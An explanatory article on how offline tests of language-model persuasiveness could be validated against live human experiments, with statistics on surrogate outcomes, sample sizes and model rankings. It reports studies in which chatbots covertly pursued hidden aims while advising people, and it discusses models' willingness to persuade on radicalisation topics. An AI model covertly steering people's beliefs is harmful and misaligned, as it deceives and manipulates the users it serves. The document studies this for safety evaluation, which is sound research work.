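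Both readings can be right, because they concern different risks. The 0.034 figure is much better evidence than the 0.36 about the risk from a company secretly adjusting a general-purpose chatbot today. It probably overstates the company's persuasive power in some respects, since the researchers paid people to chat and picked an easy issue. The laboratory figure is a better guide to the risk from someone who can hold a person in a long conversation about a chosen subject. Chen and colleagues likewise judge that chatbots probably don't pose a substantial threat to democracy at present, but expect the risk to increase as more people use them.

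## How could an offline persuasion test be validated?

To validate an offline persuasion test, researchers would score several models with it, write down what the scores predict, and then let consenting people talk to the same models. The standard for success depends on how the score will be used.

| Use | Prediction to write down in advance | Live result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering models | Which model persuades most, next most, and so on | The same order, including among models of similar ability |
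| Estimating size | Each model's effect, with a 95% interval | Small errors, and about 95% of live effects inside their intervals |
| Judging a threshold | Which models exceed the limit | Almost no models that pass offline but exceed the limit live |

### Why a correlated score can still mislead

Medical researchers often judge a drug by a surrogate outcome such as blood pressure, because heart attacks take years to count. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a surrogate should meet. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the real outcome, and the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect:

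P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

In a persuasion test, the treatment is the model that wrote the reply, the surrogate is the reply's offline score, and the outcome is the reader's change of view. The equation then holds only if replies with the same score persuade equally well on average, whichever model wrote them.

A correlation between an offline test's scores and persuasion doesn't establish that the test is valid. Suppose a developer trains a plain-spoken model to write more polished replies, and raters and readers then see 100 replies from each version.

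| | Rated low | Rated high | Average shift in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 70 replies, 2 points each | 30 replies, 6 points each | 3.2 points |
| Polished version | 30 replies, 0 points each | 70 replies, 3 points each | 2.1 points |

Across all 200 replies, those with high ratings are more persuasive, shifting readers by 3.9 points compared with 1.4 for those with low ratings. Polishing raises the share of high ratings from 30% to 70%, but it makes the model less persuasive, perhaps because readers admire a smooth reply yet feel they are being sold something.

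Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and it has happened in medicine. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. When researchers later ran a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

A researcher could catch the problem in the example by predicting readers' shifts from the ratings, then checking whether knowing which version wrote the reply improves the prediction. In the example it does, because a highly rated reply shifts readers by 6 points if one version wrote it and by 3 if the other did. Validation needs several models, because ratings that pass this check with today's models could still fail it with a new one, which may write in a style that none of them used.

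A real score can also rank replies in the wrong order if a tester mistakes it for a measure of persuasiveness. The reward model that Velez and colleagues used scored covert replies above openly persuasive ones, although open persuasion was far more effective.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared automated scores with measured changes in belief. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. The model was often pursuing a hidden aim. Nine scores were based on earlier work on manipulation and persuasion, and only one of them, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved. That correlation was just 0.137. O'Keefe's findings on human ratings were similarly discouraging.

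Language models that predicted each person's final rating directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Some of that correlation may come from the starting rating, which the models saw and which limits how far a person can move. The models' average errors ranged from 1.6 points too low to 2.8 points too high. Overestimating by 2.8 points could make an AI with a true effect of 9 points appear to exceed a 10-point limit.

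These results concern individual conversations with one model, so they don't show whether the scores could rank different models.

### The study

A validation study could work like this:

1. **Choose the models.** They should include some of similar ability, since almost any test can separate a very weak model from a very strong one.
2. **Score them offline** with every test that anyone wants to validate.
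3. **Freeze the predictions.** The researchers publish the predicted order, the predicted effects and the list of models over the limit, along with the exact instructions, judges and scoring rules.
4. **Randomise people.** Each participant talks to one of the persuasive models or has an ordinary conversation on another subject, and answers the same questions before, immediately after and some weeks later.
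5. **Report order, size and threshold separately**, as Williams and colleagues did when they separated the direction of a change in misbehaviour from its rate.

Researchers must freeze the simulated person as well as the models. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an ordinary simulated target moved 0.076 towards a naive persuader, while a more structured one moved 0.069 away from it. The choice of target also changed the ranking of leading models.

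Offline tests also need a rule for refusals, so that the results separate willingness to persuade from ability. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published offline tests on the same fifteen models in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. When one test asked models to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead 64% of the time. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

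Researchers could efficiently test many offline methods against one live experiment, and the methods disagree enough to make this worthwhile. Dementaviciute and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.25 between the eight reliable tests, and about zero when they compared only the five frontier models. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

So the tests can't all be right. If k tests have an average correlation of r with one another, their average correlation with any other ranking, including the live one, can't exceed

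√[(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k]

That limit is about 0.59 for eight tests with an average correlation of 0.25, and about 0.35 for the five frontier models. One of the eight tests might still match the live order perfectly, but nobody can tell which one without live results.

An offline persuasion test should also predict live results better than simpler measures do. In Dementaviciute and colleagues' study, one test's ranking correlated at 0.90 with a measure of general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models were also more persuasive with human participants. An offline score might therefore predict how models rank in live persuasion only because it tracks general ability, in which case a developer could use an ordinary knowledge test instead.

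### How many people?

Suppose researchers want to distinguish a model that wins deltas 15% of the time from one that wins them 18% of the time. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. The number of posts each model must answer is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.82) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,400

Testing five models would require 12,000 posts. The Zurich team answered 1,061 in about four months. At that pace, the study would take nearly four years, and the models would be obsolete before it ended.

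Survey experiments need fewer people if researchers measure attitudes beforehand. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two models, when people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, each model needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of 0.06 SD between two models would take about 4,360 people per model. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that to about 1,570 if those answers have a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones.

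Everyday use is much harder to study because the effects are small. Judging from the precision that Velez and colleagues achieved, it would take about 2,800 people per model to distinguish their covert effect of 0.034 SD from one twice as large. That is more people than completed their whole experiment. Testing five models at their response rate would require inviting about 27 million voters, but the voter files for the three states they used have email addresses for only 13 million.

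It therefore makes sense to use a survey experiment to compare how persuasive many models are once a conversation begins, and a field study of one or two models to measure how often such conversations happen.

### How many models?

Recruiting more participants doesn't make up for having too few models. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. A useless test would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the live order exactly and the same chance of reversing it, so a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 1.7%. If the test swaps two adjacent models, the rank correlation is still 0.9, but the p-value rises to 8.3%.

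| Models | Rank correlation needed for two-sided 5% significance |
|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible, even with a perfect match |
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.52 |

Requiring a perfect match can also fail a good test, because the live order contains errors too. Suppose the five models' true effects are spaced 2 points apart, and each live estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points. The experiment would put any two neighbouring models in the wrong order about 16% of the time. Even a flawless offline test would match the whole live order at most about half the time.

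Five models also provide little evidence about whether the test can predict the size of live effects or identify models above a danger threshold. Even if all five live effects fell inside their 95% intervals, such intervals might capture only 55% of live effects in general, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than 10% of dangerous models would take 29 dangerous models with no misses. Few researchers will have that many, so threshold claims will probably have to rest on evidence that the test consistently overstates live effects.

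### What pooling adds

Testing on several topics guards against a ranking of models that holds on only one. Suppose model A is on average 2 points more persuasive than model B, but the gap varies between topics with a standard deviation of 3 points. An experiment on one randomly chosen topic would put B ahead about 25% of the time, however many people took part. Averaging over nine topics would reduce that to about 2%.

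Testing five models on nine topics still covers only five models, though, and a judge that overrates one model's style may do so on every topic.

Adding a new generation of models helps more. If an offline test ranked two groups of five models and swapped one pair of neighbours in each, neither result would be significant alone, but the combined p-value would be about 0.4%. That calculation treats the groups as independent, but if the second group consists of successors to the first, they may keep the same order because each company's models share a style. The test should then have to predict the new order better than assuming the order hasn't changed. Versions of a single model are even less informative, which limited what Wilm and Normann could conclude from their five groups at OTTO.

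### A live ranking that already exists

The best recent data for such a comparison come from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, in which Chen, Kalla and Le ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to a persuasive chatbot or a placebo, such as an unrelated video, and measured support for a $15 minimum wage or for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition.

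The August 2025 experiment compared Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, each arguing one side of each issue. On immigration, the chatbots moved support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. The November experiment used Grok 4 and newer models, and had them argue against the participant's existing view. In each experiment, half of the chatbots had plain instructions to persuade and half had instructions to rely on information. The table gives the November results.

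| Model | Overall effect (points) | Plain instructions | Information instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude ranked first and Grok last overall in both experiments, and Chen, Kalla and Le describe the ranking as stable across issues and sides. The order of the models in between is less certain. On the minimum wage in November, Claude led Grok by 6 points, a clear difference, but GPT-5 led Gemini by only 0.9 points, and each estimate had a standard error of 1.4.

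The ranking was much less stable across instructions. GPT-5 came first with plain instructions and last with information instructions. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.4. In August, GPT-4.1 had also fallen from second place to last. An offline test that used different instructions from the live system could therefore get the order wrong even if it scored every reply accurately.

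No published study seems to have compared an offline persuasion score with this ranking. Dementaviciute and colleagues didn't use any human ranking of models, and none of their fifteen models appears in this one. They did check one AI judge against people's verdicts on which of two arguments was better. The judge agreed with people 77% of the time, but those verdicts don't show whether either argument changed anyone's mind.

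Researchers could fill part of the gap cheaply by running offline tests on the seven models Chen, Kalla and Le used, if the companies still offer them. This would be only a first check, because the live ranking is already public and a tester could adjust the method until it matched. The live experiments also measured attitudes only immediately after arranged conversations. Chen, Kalla and Le mention human comparisons of 19 and 24 models, which would give more statistical power, but those models are older and the larger comparison used single messages.

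### What to log

A developer who wants to validate future tests can start collecting the right records now. Besides randomly chosen instructions and the probability of each choice, a useful log would include:

- **The exact system.** This means the model version, the full instructions, and any filter that edits replies, such as the one on Velez and colleagues' platform.
- **An offline score for each reply**, so that researchers can check whether replies with equal scores persuade equally well.
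- **Attitudes before and after**, with a later follow-up.
- **Exposure.** The log should record how many conversations offered an opening, how many contained the message, and when the person last saw it. People with no exposure must stay in the data.
- **Refusals and dropouts**, by group. In Velez and colleagues' experiment about 81% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout probably didn't distort the comparison.

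### Does testing dangerous persuasion mean performing it?

*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a review of 30 automated methods, lists ethical constraints, cost and slowness as reasons to avoid human studies. The ethical objection is serious because proving that a test detects dangerous persuaders would seem to require exposing people to one.

Researchers could measure the same skills on harmless topics, with participants' consent. People can agree to be persuaded without knowing the topic or which side the AI will argue. Velez and colleagues told participants beforehand that they might see persuasive information, and the platform immediately alerted the team to unsafe conversations. Shen and colleagues hid the chatbot's aim during the conversation, avoided extreme topics, and explained the aim to everyone afterwards. The Zurich team did not ask for consent from the people it was trying to persuade.

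This answer works reasonably well for ordinary political persuasion but less well for the most dangerous kinds, because models differ in what they will agree to argue. In the November experiment, the chatbots refused to persuade in only one conversation. But Kowal, Timm and colleagues, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Claude may be more persuasive on the minimum wage, but Gemini would be more dangerous if a user wanted to radicalise someone.

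An offline test may also be more accurate for some aims than others. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's predictions of belief change correlated at 0.54 with the real changes when the chatbot had personal information and a harmful aim. When the aim was beneficial, no model's correlation exceeded 0.34. The typical size of the errors didn't differ significantly between conditions for three of the four models, so this isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that accuracy on benign aims carries over to harmful ones.

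Consent can also change the result, since people who expect persuasion may be more guarded. And debriefing may not fully undo a change of mind, because people can keep a belief after learning that the reason for it was false. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs before the debriefing, so we can't tell from their results how well it worked. In future studies, researchers should start with mild topics, ask the same question again after the debriefing, and move to more sensitive topics only if people's views return to where they began.
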